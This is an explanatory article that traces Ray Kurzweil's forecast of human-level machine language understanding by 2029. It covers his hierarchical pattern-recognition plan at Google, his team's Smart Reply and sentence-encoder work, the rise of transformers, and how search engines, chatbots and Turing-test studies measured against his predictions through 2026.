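# Ray Kurzweil's forecast, made at Google, of human-level language understanding by 2029

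## What Kurzweil forecast between 2012 and 2014

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer, best known for predicting that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. In December 2012 he joined Google as a director of engineering to work on natural language understanding, a computer's ability to work out what ordinary language means and respond accordingly. Over the next fifteen months he repeated the 2029 date in interviews and talks. He also predicted that within five to ten years, search engines would read web pages for their meaning.

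Kurzweil had worked on machines that handle language since the 1970s. According to CSQ's *Ray Kurzweil*, a magazine profile from January 2015, he built the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, in 1976, and later the first commercially marketed large-vocabulary speech recognition. According to the same profile, Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive, read an advance copy of Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind* (2012), which sets out a theory of how the brain recognises patterns. Kurzweil asked Page to invest in developing the ideas, and Page asked why he didn't do it at Google. Kurzweil said in The Japan Times in February 2014 that Page had promised him the independence he had enjoyed in his own company, plus "Google-scale resources".

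Kurzweil started at Google on 17 December 2012, working on machine learning and language processing, according to The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012). Google's research director, Peter Norvig, praised his "ambitious, long-term thinking" in the AFP news agency's report, *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012). Kurzweil said the company's only particular instruction was to help bring natural language understanding to Google.

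### Search in 2012, and Watson

Search engines of that time mainly found pages containing the words a user had typed and ranked them, in large part by counting how many other pages linked to them. Kurzweil described the ranking to an audience of technology executives in February 2014, in an interview that Steve Rosenbush reported for The Wall Street Journal: if many pages point to a page, it must be important, and this had "worked very well". Neither step requires the machine to understand what a page means. Suppose a page contains the sentence "John sold his red Volvo to Mary", and a user asks who owns the car now. The question and the page have almost no words in common, and having more links to the page would not make up for that.

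Google had already begun to move past pure word matching. In *Ray Kurzweil’s Job At Google*, a February 2014 Search Engine Land article, Matt McGee pointed out that a user could ask how old Barack Obama was, follow up with "How tall is he?", and get an answer about Obama. McGee also mentioned Hummingbird, a Google algorithm meant to interpret the meaning behind the words in queries and pages. Kurzweil acknowledged that Google could read "with a little bit of understanding", but he wanted it to understand the content properly.

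His usual point of comparison was Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson searched a large store of text for passages relevant to a clue, collected candidate answers and ranked them by how well the text supported each. Kurzweil admired the result. In a Times of India interview from August 2013 (Press and Appearances, *By 2029, computers will match human intelligence*, 2013), he recalled a clue that asked for a rhyming name for a long, tiresome speech delivered by a frothy pie topping. Watson answered "meringue harangue". He said it had processed 200 million pages and scored higher than the two best human players combined.

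Six months later he was blunter about how Watson had done so. In remarks quoted by Search Engine Land, he called it "a pretty weak reader" that used "a sort of pattern matching" and made up in quantity for what it missed on each page. In the same remarks, he said Watson did not understand that when John sells his red Volvo to Mary, a transaction takes place and ownership passes to her. His team planned to encode that kind of knowledge across tens of billions of pages. This is the most concrete thing he said about what understanding would consist of, namely inferring consequences that a sentence leaves unstated.

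### The statements in order

Fortune's January 2013 interview with Kurzweil, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), opened with the question of how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain. "I've consistently said 2029," Kurzweil answered. He said computers would already be ahead if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, but people were still better at emotional intelligence, such as being funny or sexy or expressing love convincingly. He called these abilities the cutting edge of human intelligence, not a sideshow.

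In the Times of India interview that August, Kurzweil said that understanding emotion is key to understanding language, and that language is key to understanding knowledge. So for Kurzweil, a machine that parsed every sentence correctly but missed the jokes would fall short of human level.

In February 2014, Rosenbush reported Kurzweil's nearer forecast, that search engines would start to appear much more human-like within five to eight years, between 2019 and 2022. They would respond to long and complex questions, understand the documents they were searching, and look out for information that might be useful to the user. Kurzweil expected them to help with longer-term projects as well as one-off questions. The same month, The Japan Times reported his forecast that by 2029 computers would understand what people say, learn from experience, make jokes, tell stories and even flirt. He added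 that he was now "pretty much at the median" of expert opinion, though the article mentions no survey to support this.

In March 2014, a month after the Journal event, Kurzweil gave the TED talk *Get ready for hybrid thinking* (Kurzweil, 2014). It was mainly about the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and about one day extending it with computing power in the cloud. According to *The hierarchy in your brain* (Press and Appearances, 2014), he also said that in five to ten years search engines would read the billions of pages on the web "for understanding". This moved the end of his forecast window from 2022 to 2024.

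Kurzweil made two predictions that people often treat as one, though they can come true or fail separately. He expected human-level language understanding by 2029, and search that reads for meaning between 2019 and 2022, or between 2019 and 2024 in the looser version. The search did not require human-level understanding. Kurzweil's remark about Watson explains how a machine that reads each page worse than a person does can still be very useful if it reads all of them.

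The search forecast also began well before 2014. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that computers would read on their own, and understand and model what they had read, "by the second decade of the twenty-first century". By 2014 that decade was nearly half over and he said it would take at least five more years, though he had not changed the 2029 date.

### The Turing test and a checklist

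Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 uses the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, without seeing either, and has to decide which is which. The computer tries to pass as the human. Kurzweil explained the test in these terms in *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, in his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990).

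Turing left the rules of his test loose. Elsewhere in the same book, in *Passing the Turing Test*, Kurzweil predicted that this would lead to a long period in which some program "arguably" passes while experts complain that the judge was naive or the interview too short. Only later would no reasonable person familiar with the field doubt that computers could pass. He thought Turing had this later stage in mind, and that reaching it would take advanced language understanding and a vast store of common sense.

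Taken together, the statements come to six abilities:

1. Search that reads documents for their meaning and takes long, complex questions. Dated: 2019 to 2022 in the Journal's report. The TED version, 2019 to 2024, covers the reading only.
2. Inference, as in knowing that Mary owns the Volvo once John has sold it to her. Not dated. Kurzweil described it as what his team was working on.
3. Dialogue, in which the computer answers a user's questions in an intelligent exchange, having read everything on the web and every page of every book. Not dated.
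4. Humour and emotion, including jokes, stories and flirtation. Dated: 2029.
5. Written conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's. Dated: 2029.
6. An assistant that answers before being asked, by looking out for information its user might want. Dated: 2019 to 2022, as part of the search forecast.

Kurzweil gave no dates for inference and dialogue, but a computer could hardly pass for a person in conversation without them, so they would have to arrive by 2029 if his forecast is right. Because he talked about both as part of the search project, it would be fair to expect them sooner.

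### Why 2029

In 1990 Kurzweil was much less precise, putting the undisputed passing of the Turing test "sometime between 2020 and 2070". He added that there was no assurance he would do better than Turing, who had expected success by 2000. He named the single year, 2029, later. In Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, his publisher traces that date to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

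A trend in the price of computing narrowed the range. Kurzweil calls it the law of accelerating returns, meaning that each generation of a technology helps engineers design the next, so progress compounds. In the 2001 essay he plotted how much speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

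Kurzweil's essay explains the shape of the curve with a simple model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially and speeds up the learning, the equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, and the growth rate itself keeps rising. He offers the model as a simplification, and it is debatable whether knowledge grows this way, but the model does reproduce the shortening doubling times.

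Kurzweil's target was the computing power of one human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and about a thousand times as much by 2030. Errors in the estimate did not worry him much, because on an exponential curve they change the date only a little. At one doubling a year, an error by a factor of 100 moves the date by between six and seven years.

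The 2005 book has more cautious numbers. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, laid out the book's argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He expects the world to be spending at least $10¹² a year on computing by then, which would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year. He estimates that all living human brains combined also perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, or roughly 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people. These steps lead to his date of 2045 for the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. AI Impacts judged that the 2029 claim appears to rest on the same reasoning.

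Between the essay and the book, the forecast for what $1,000 would buy around 2030 fell from a thousand brains' worth of computing to about ten. That still supports the date, which requires only one brain's worth, but with a much smaller margin. Computing per dollar has since grown more slowly than doubling every year. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is a little over 13 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of around 260,000.

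Kurzweil was clear that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, and to arrive in time because the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data it produced were also doubling every year. This is the weakest part of the case for a particular year. As AI Impacts pointed out, the argument implies that software will develop fast in some sense, but Kurzweil never measures that progress in years or compares it with the hardware curve. A doubling of scan resolution doesn't translate into any known amount of progress on understanding a sentence. The computing trend makes 2029 a reasonable rough estimate of when a brain's worth of calculation will become cheap, but it can't be used to predict when anyone will know what software to run.

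### The charge of loopholes

Kurzweil's record as a forecaster was already in dispute when Google hired him. In a long critique published by IEEE Spectrum in 2010, *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the 2029 timeline highly unrealistic. But he objected mainly to the wording of Kurzweil's predictions, most of which, he wrote, "come with so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable". His opening example was a line from a 2005 talk: "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, that was false. If it meant that small devices would take over much of what computers did, it was hardly a prediction, because people in the audience may well have had such devices in their pockets already.

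Kurzweil defended his record in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, dated October 2010. He graded all 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, marking 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He argued that critics pick out the few misses and ignore the rest. He also pointed out that when he made the predictions, critics had said they were off by decades or centuries, or would never come true, not just that they were a few years too early.

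That last point is a good one, but the grading partly supports Rennie. Kurzweil marked correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, partly because people carried music players and phones in their shirt pockets. His count of the predictions also changed. Earlier in 2010, in a reply to a blogger that Rennie quotes, he had counted 108.

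He applied the same tolerance to 2029. Kurzweil had a wager on the Turing test with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and in the 2010 defence he imagined a computer that fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He conceded that Kapor would win the money, but said his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". The example allows for a four-year delay, and a conversation test with agreed rules is hard to reinterpret afterwards. The search forecast is easier to reinterpret, because Kurzweil never said how anyone would check that a search engine "understands" a page, beyond the one example of the Volvo.

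## The method Kurzweil planned and the one that worked, 2013 to 2020

Kurzweil had already published his design when he came to Google. In *How to Create a Mind*, he argues that the neocortex uses one algorithm throughout, and that software using the same algorithm could learn language much as a person does. He calls this the pattern recognition theory of mind. In his interview with O'Keefe, he described the basic unit as a module of roughly 100 neurons that learns to recognise a pattern. He said a human neocortex has about 300 million modules, or some 30 billion neurons. He also admitted that the idea contradicts much of neuroscience, which assumes that different brain regions run different algorithms.

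### Three hundred million pattern recognisers

The modules form a hierarchy, with each level more abstract than the one below. Kurzweil gave his standard example in his 2014 TED talk, transcribed as *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking (Full Transcript)*. Some modules respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. Their output feeds a module for the whole letter, which feeds one for the word "apple". About fifteen levels higher, he said, are modules for "That was ironic" and "That's funny". He told the audience that the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath these modules, not in the modules themselves. He could therefore treat humour as the same kind of problem as spelling, with more levels.

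Signals also travel downwards. Once the "apple" module has received A, P, P and L, it signals the modules for E to lower their thresholds, so a sloppy shape that they would normally reject counts as an E.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the last letter is a smudge whose shape is twice as likely to appear when the letter is not an E as when it is. If p is the chance of an E before anyone looks at the smudge, the chance afterwards is p / (p + 2(1 − p)). With no context, p might be 10%, and the smudge lowers the chance to about 5%. If the letters A-P-P-L have already raised p to 90%, the smudge lowers the chance only to about 82%.

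Kurzweil proposed to build this in software with hierarchical hidden Markov models, having used hidden Markov models in his commercial speech recognition systems. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of unseen states. It requires the probability that each state follows another and the probability that each state produces a given observation. In the example, the 0.9 is how often E comes next, and the factor of two comes from how often each letter produces such a smudge. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the next state depends only on the current one, so the prediction would use the L but not the whole of A-P-P-L. The hierarchical version makes "apple" a state that contains a sequence of letters, each of which contains a sequence of strokes.

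Kurzweil planned to build the system's upper levels by having it read. In *How to Make a Mind* (2013), a book excerpt, he wrote that such a system can learn only one or two levels at a time. He would start with networks that had already learned to recognise speech, print and sentence structure. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, gaining a new conceptual level each time. He also wanted a "critical-thinking module" to search in the background for ideas that contradict each other.

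He didn't expect pattern recognition to be enough alone. In the excerpt, he recommends combining it with exact, codified knowledge like that in Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from data its makers have checked by hand. He had a similar combination in mind at Google. He told *MIT Technology Review* (2013) that he had an idea for "a graphical way to represent the semantic meaning of language", and he planned to use the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of things and the relations between them. In such a scheme, the sentence about John's Volvo might become a sale with a seller, a buyer and an object, plus a rule that the buyer then owns the object.

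### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, attacked the theory in The New Yorker within weeks of the book's publication, under the headline *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*. He thought only the name was new, since the theory resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and even more strongly the "hierarchical temporal memory" of the computer designer Jeff Hawkins. Marcus also wanted a working computer model as proof, and pointed out that programmers had already built many similar machines, which often performed poorly.

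Danaylov (2012) interviewed Marcus about the article that December in *Gary Marcus on AI*. In a much later note on the interview, published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Danaylov summarised Marcus's view that the mind is a "kluge", a messy patchwork left by evolution, and that intelligence takes more than matching patterns. The real disagreement is over whether the cortex is one algorithm repeated 300 million times, which is all engineers would then need to discover, or a patchwork, which might require them to discover a great many algorithms.

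The complaint about originality doesn't affect whether the theory is true, but the demand for a working model is fair. In the TED talk, over a year later, Kurzweil said there was now "a plethora of evidence" for his thesis, but he cited brain scans rather than a machine that could read.

### Smart Reply

Kurzweil's team got to try the idea on email. Google already had a feature called Smart Reply, which offered users a few short answers to a message. In Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email*, a Google researcher recalled that Bálint Miklós of the Gmail team had asked whether such a feature was possible. The researcher replied that it sounded too much like passing the Turing test to get their hopes up. In *Smart Reply*, a 2016 paper that Kurzweil did not co-author, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues reported that the feature was soon helping with 10% of all replies sent from mobile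 devices in Google's Inbox app.

His team rebuilt the part that chooses the replies. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, with Kurzweil as the last of nine authors, described the new version. It doesn't compose anything. It picks from a fixed list of replies, which the developers selected from millions of common messages, in these steps:

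1. The software looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for every word and short run of words in the email, and adds them together. The short runs preserve some of the word order: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but different pairs.
2. A neural network turns the sum into a vector for the whole email. A second network has already done the same for every reply on the list.
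3. The software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. This sum, the dot product, is the reply's score.
4. The replies with the highest scores go on to a last stage, which removes near-duplicates and makes sure that a user who sees two ways of saying yes also sees a way of saying no.

Suppose an email asking about lunch has the vector (1, 2). A reply that accepts, with the vector (2, 1), scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. A reply thanking someone for photographs, with the vector (1, −1), scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The real vectors each had 500 numbers, which the networks learned from about 300 million pairs of emails and replies. The pairs were split into batches of up to 50, and the networks were trained to score each email's true reply higher than the other replies in its batch.

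Given the true reply and 99 random ones, the best version ranked the true one first 52% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. At first, users clicked on suggestions only 67% as often as they had with the original system, because the replies were too long and specific. For example, the model ranked "It's printed" above "Yes, I did" as a reply to "Did you manage to print the document?" A bonus for common phrases raised the click rate to 88% of the original system's, and further changes raised it to 104%, with about a hundredth of the original system's response time.

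Henderson and colleagues cite *How to Create a Mind* and say that they adopted its hierarchical structure, but the resemblance is slight. In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) describe two layers of hierarchy, one that processes features such as the subject line and the body of the email separately and another that combines them. The networks are also feed-forward, meaning that signals go only upwards, so nothing corresponds to the "apple" module alerting the modules for E. The live trial did not isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the team introduced the two-layer structure together with better training data. The rise from 88% to 104% could have come from either.

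By this time the team had also moved away from encoding meaning explicitly. Henderson and colleagues criticise hand-made representations of meaning as brittle and limited to situations that the designer imagined. They write instead that a system "shows evidence of understanding when it offers useful responses", which is a much weaker standard than the Volvo example. A program can suggest "Congratulations!" to someone who has just sold a car, even if it doesn't represent who owns the car.

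### Sentences as vectors, and Talk to Books

The team next applied the approach to sentences in general. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, released software that turns any English sentence into a sentence embedding, a vector of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Kurzweil was the last of thirteen authors. To compare two sentences, the software measures the angle between their vectors u and v:

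similarity = 1 − arccos(u·v / (|u| |v|)) / π

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for instance, each have a length of 5, and their dot product is 24. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 24/25, which makes the angle about 16 degrees and the similarity 0.91. Two vectors at right angles score 0.5, and opposite ones score 0. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, scores from the more accurate of the two versions had a correlation of 0.78 with those ratings.

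The embeddings also greatly reduced the need for labelled data. Cer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether phrases from film reviews were positive or negative. With the embeddings and 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier was right 84.9% of the time. The best network trained from scratch needed all of the roughly 67,000 examples to do as well. So the vectors already contained most of the information the task required, which the encoder had learned from web text, conversations and other tasks.

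Talk to Books, which Google opened to the public in April 2018, used this technique for search. *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* (Kurzweil and Bernstein, 2018) reports that the developers trained its models on a billion conversation-like pairs of sentences to learn what a good response looks like. A user typed a question or a remark, and the software searched over 100,000 books for the sentences that best responded to it, "with no dependence on keyword matching". School Library Journal's *Google's New Talk to Books* put the total at 600 million sentences. This was the closest the team came in public to the search engine that Kurzweil had forecast. However, the World Economic Forum's *Google’s new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* (2018) reported him as saying that it wasn't meant to replace keyword search.

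Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it for *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?* (2019), a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*. They asked, "Who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver?" Six of the twenty answers identified Judas, while nine were about Micah, a much more obscure figure from the Book of Judges. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", Judas appeared in only 10% of the answers. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", he disappeared from the top twenty.

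They chose the questions themselves and report only a handful, so we can't tell from these trials how often Talk to Books failed. But a search by meaning should cope with rewording, and these results suggest that the vectors still depended heavily on the choice of words. They also asked who was the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980, and the software failed, presumably because no sentence in its books stated the answer. A person could work it out from a list of justices and their dates of birth. Talk to Books could only retrieve single sentences, and Kurzweil and Bernstein themselves warned that a good match might be out of context. It couldn't combine two facts, so it would have found Mary's Volvo only if some author had written that Mary owned it.

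### The transformer

One of the two versions of the Universal Sentence Encoder used a new kind of neural network, the transformer. Eight researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, led by Ashish Vaswani, had introduced it in 2017 to translate between languages. Most large language models since have used it, and they work roughly as follows.

The software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. It then adds information about each token's position, because otherwise "John sold Mary the car" and "Mary sold John the car" would produce the same set of vectors.

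Next comes attention, the step in which each token takes in information from others. The network computes three new vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for what the token is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value for the information it passes on. To update token i, the network compares i's query with the key of each token j and turns the results into weights:

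weight of j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / (the sum of the same expression over all the tokens)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The network then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. In the sentence "John sold his Volvo to Mary because she needed a car", suppose that only "Mary" and "John" matter for the token "she", and that the scores inside the exponential are 2 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". The exponentials are about 7.4 and 1, so "Mary" gets a weight of 0.88 and "John" 0.12. The updated vector for "she" carries mostly information about Mary. The scores come from matrices that the network adjusts during training. Cer and colleagues note that doubling the length of a sentence roughly quadruples the work, because every token has to be compared with every other.

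A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention and this network make up one layer, and a model stacks many layers, so later layers work on vectors that already include information from other tokens.

To predict the next token, the model turns the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training consists of showing the model real text and adjusting all its matrices to make the true next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 3.9 if p is 0.02 and 0.2 if p is 0.8. Given the text "John sold his red Volvo to Mary. The car now belongs to", a model that has learned how sales work will give "Mary" a high probability. A model that only repeats the most recent or most frequent names will often be wrong on sentences like this.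 Training therefore rewards the kind of inference Kurzweil wanted to encode, without anyone writing down a rule about ownership.

BERT and GPT-3 established the approach. Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google released BERT in October 2018, and the company later used it in Search. Training hides some of the tokens in a passage, and BERT learns to predict them from the words on both sides. This is very close to the example of the smudged letter in "apple", with a word in place of the letter. OpenAI had been training transformers to predict the next token since 2018. Its GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. It could often do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

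### How the plan compares

Kurzweil was right that the system should learn its own hierarchy from text. He was also right about the use of context, since a model trained to predict the next token mainly does what his "apple" module does when it expects an E after A-P-P-L. But in his plan the levels were letters, words and ideas, and the system would learn them one or two at a time. A transformer's layers are all trained together, and none is assigned a particular kind of content in advance.

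He also judged the scale correctly. According to *Deep learning* (2013), Page warned him that it would be "very difficult" to give an independent company the data and computing power the project needed. OpenAI, which was independent of Google, later trained GPT-3 on computers supplied by Microsoft.

The main advance did not require encoding meaning explicitly. GPT-3 contains no Knowledge Graph and no separate table of buyers and sellers, and whatever it has learned about sales is spread across its 175 billion parameters. That makes its knowledge broad but hard to inspect or correct, which is one reason Kurzweil's idea of adding exact, codified knowledge still has some merit.

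The brain contributed least. Artificial neural networks take their name and some early inspiration from it, but attention came out of work on machine translation, and Vaswani's team didn't derive the transformer from scans of the cortex. Kurzweil had argued that reverse engineering the brain would produce the software in time for his 2029 forecast. Language software did improve enormously in time, but by a different route, so its progress doesn't confirm his theory of the neocortex. It doesn't vindicate Marcus's doubts about pattern recognition either, since a single, repeated, learned design went much further with language than his criticism suggested.

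### Who deserves the credit

Researchers outside Kurzweil's team invented the transformer, BERT and GPT-3, and he did not co-write the papers that introduced them. The wider use of word vectors at Google also owed much to others. According to Google Research's *Natural Language Understanding*, the Google Brain group released word2vec, an influential program for learning word vectors, in 2013.

The team can take credit for the second version of Smart Reply, the Universal Sentence Encoder and Talk to Books. Kurzweil's own contribution is harder to establish. The papers cite his book as the source of the idea of hierarchy, but Kurzweil and Bernstein say that Brian Strope and Yunhsuan Sung led the core work on semantic search and that three other engineers led the work on fast matching.

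The team's most useful legacy may be a training method that has little to do with the neocortex, in which the other answers in each batch serve as wrong answers. In 2020, Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues at Facebook used this method to build an influential system for finding passages that answer questions, and cited the Smart Reply paper among earlier work that had used it.

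## Search engines, assistants and conversation tests, 2019 to 2026

Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, the first year of the period in which Kurzweil had predicted that search based on meaning would arrive. According to The Next Web, the company estimated that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

### Search that reads for meaning

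The Register (2019) reported one of Google's own examples of how BERT changed its search results, the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Before BERT, the search engine returned results for an American going to Brazil, but with BERT it correctly treated the traveller as Brazilian. Both readings use the same keywords, and only the word "to" and its position distinguish them.

Engadget's *Google now understands more conversational search queries* (2019) gave a second example, "How old was Taylor Swift when Kanye went on stage?" Google had previously answered with a video of the incident, but now showed a passage from a BBC article that gave Swift's age. It interpreted the question better, but didn't have to work out her age because the article stated it. For "what state is south of Nebraska", it still returned results about a community called South Nebraska instead of the answer,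 Kansas. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, called language understanding "an ongoing challenge".

Kurzweil had also forecast that search engines would handle long and complex questions. In May 2021, Google announced a newer model, MUM, using the example of someone who has hiked Mount Adams and wants to know how to prepare differently for Mount Fuji. Google said that search engines could not yet answer this as an expert would, and that people needed about eight searches for such a task. So by Google's account, the forecast had not yet come true, with a year and a half left in the stricter window.

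Search engines began using large language models to write answers. The software finds relevant pages and puts their text into a model's prompt, and the model writes an answer with links. Perplexity, a start-up, launched a search engine of this kind in December 2022, and Microsoft added this kind of search to Bing in February 2023. Google began showing AI Overviews, written summaries above the usual links, to all its American users in May 2024. A year later it added AI Mode, which splits a long question into parts, searches for each one and accepts follow-up questions.

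Kurzweil's prediction for 2019 to 2022 therefore came true only if a start-up's product from the last month of that period counts. His prediction for 2019 to 2024 came true comfortably, and Google also met that deadline.

In its first weeks, Google's AI Overviews advised adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. The advice came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Google's system had found a relevant page and reproduced it accurately, but did not recognize the joke.

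### Inference and dialogue

Today's leading chatbots easily solve the problem about John's red Volvo. In 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil was still criticizing language models with a similar problem. He said a model could answer that ten elephants have 40 legs, but didn't seem to understand the question when he asked about 11 elephants. He wanted models to combine a few facts. This criticism is out of date, because by 2026 language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

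Chatbots reached a mass audience when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kurzweil had described a computer that answers questions after reading everything on the web and in books, and chatbots come fairly close to this. Their main weakness is that many of them answer questions even when they lack the information.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

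These rates are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model answers a fraction a of all questions correctly and answers a fraction g of the rest wrongly, its wrong answers make up g(1 − a) of the total. Suppose two models both get 60% right. If g is 59% for the first, it is wrong on about 24% of all questions. If g is 4% for the second, it is wrong on fewer than 2% and declines to answer about 38%.

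This kind of guessing is mostly a failure of knowledge, since a model can fully understand a question and still lack the fact. Guessing rates vary so much between models of similar ability that they probably depend a lot on how each company trains its models to handle doubt.

Voters ran into a related problem before the American elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude's maker, Anthropic, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. An outdated deadline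 is again a failure of knowledge, and reading the whole web doesn't prevent it, because the web contains both the old deadline and the new one. Some of the other errors could have come from misreading a page, but the error rates alone don't separate misreading from lack of knowledge.

### Humour and emotion

Kurzweil considered emotional skills the hardest part of understanding language. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. The questions describe a situation and ask, for example, what someone is likely to feel or how best to respond. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. This is strong evidence that models can recognise a good answer, though choosing a response from a list is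 easier than comforting a friend.

*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared the humour of internet memes written by people, by people working with a language model, and by the model alone. Raters found the model's memes the funniest on average, but the funniest individual memes came from people. On this task, the model had reached human level if that means the level of an ordinary person, but not if it means that of a good comedian.

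### Conversation that passes for human

A machine taking a Turing test has to handle humour and emotion in live conversation. Jones and Bergen (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023) ran a simple version online, in which a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. The best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games. People passed in only 66%, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows scripted rules, passed in 22%.

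Turing's own format is harder, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competing with the machine. The judge had five minutes to chat with both in side-by-side windows, then chose which one was human. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose it as the human, so a machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about 50%.

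Some models received only a basic prompt, which gave them some background facts and told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

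| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A score near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying, but ELIZA's scores show that most judges could spot a weak program. Chance also affects the scores. Over 150 games, the standard error of a win rate around 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 4 percentage points, so random guessing would produce a score between roughly 42% and 58% about 95% of the time. LLaMa's 56% in the longer games is inside that range, GPT-5's 59% is barely outside it, and GPT-4.5's 76%, from 147 games, is far outside it.

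GPT-4.5 could be more convincing than a real person because the judges were comparing each partner with their ideas of a human and of an AI. Some chose ELIZA for the same reason, including one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players, who had no persona to help them, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

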